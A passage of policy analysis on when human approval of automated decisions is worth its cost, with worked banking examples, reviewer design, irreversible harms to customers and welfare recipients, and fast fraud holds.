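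None of these arrangements replaces human approval when an error would cause grave, irreversible harm. One reason is that review in such cases can prevent far more harm than it costs. If 1% of proposed actions are wrong, a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones, and each 20-minute review costs $20, then review prevents 6 errors in every 1,000 cases for $20,000, or about $3,300 per error. That is far too much to spend on preventing a mistake over a $25 fee. But if the bank is repossessing homes and each wrongful repossession does $50,000 of harm, the same $20,000 prevents $300,000 of harm.

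A reviewer's mistakes also do less harm if she can only stop an action. If she overrules a correct recommendation to repossess, at worst she delays the repossession. If she does this in 10 of the 1,000 cases and each delay costs the lender $1,000, the lender loses $10,000, which is small compared with the harm she prevents.

Case-by-case approval does not work if it is nominal, as it was when Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches. Serious cases need a reviewer who handles only a few a day, reads the original documents, forms a view before seeing the model's recommendation, and is not penalized for disagreeing. A bank can afford to staff such reviews only if it stops asking people to approve trivial cases, so individual approval works well alongside sorting uses by how serious their consequences are.

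Deciding which harms are irreversible is hard because the answer depends on the person affected as well as the action. A bank can restore a card limit in seconds, but the customer may already have missed a rent payment. A welfare agency can reinstate a payment it ended, but a family that goes two months without money may lose its home. A public body could treat such decisions as irreversible unless it can restore the person to her earlier position and compensate her for the interval.

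The most difficult cases are those that need fast action. If a fraudster is emptying an account, the money may be gone before a person can approve a hold. An AI agent could hold the payment immediately and let an employee decide within the hour whether to release it. This would replace a possibly irreversible loss with a short delay, but only if the bank has somebody on duty to decide. A customer buying a house on a Friday afternoon may lose it if her deposit is held until Monday.
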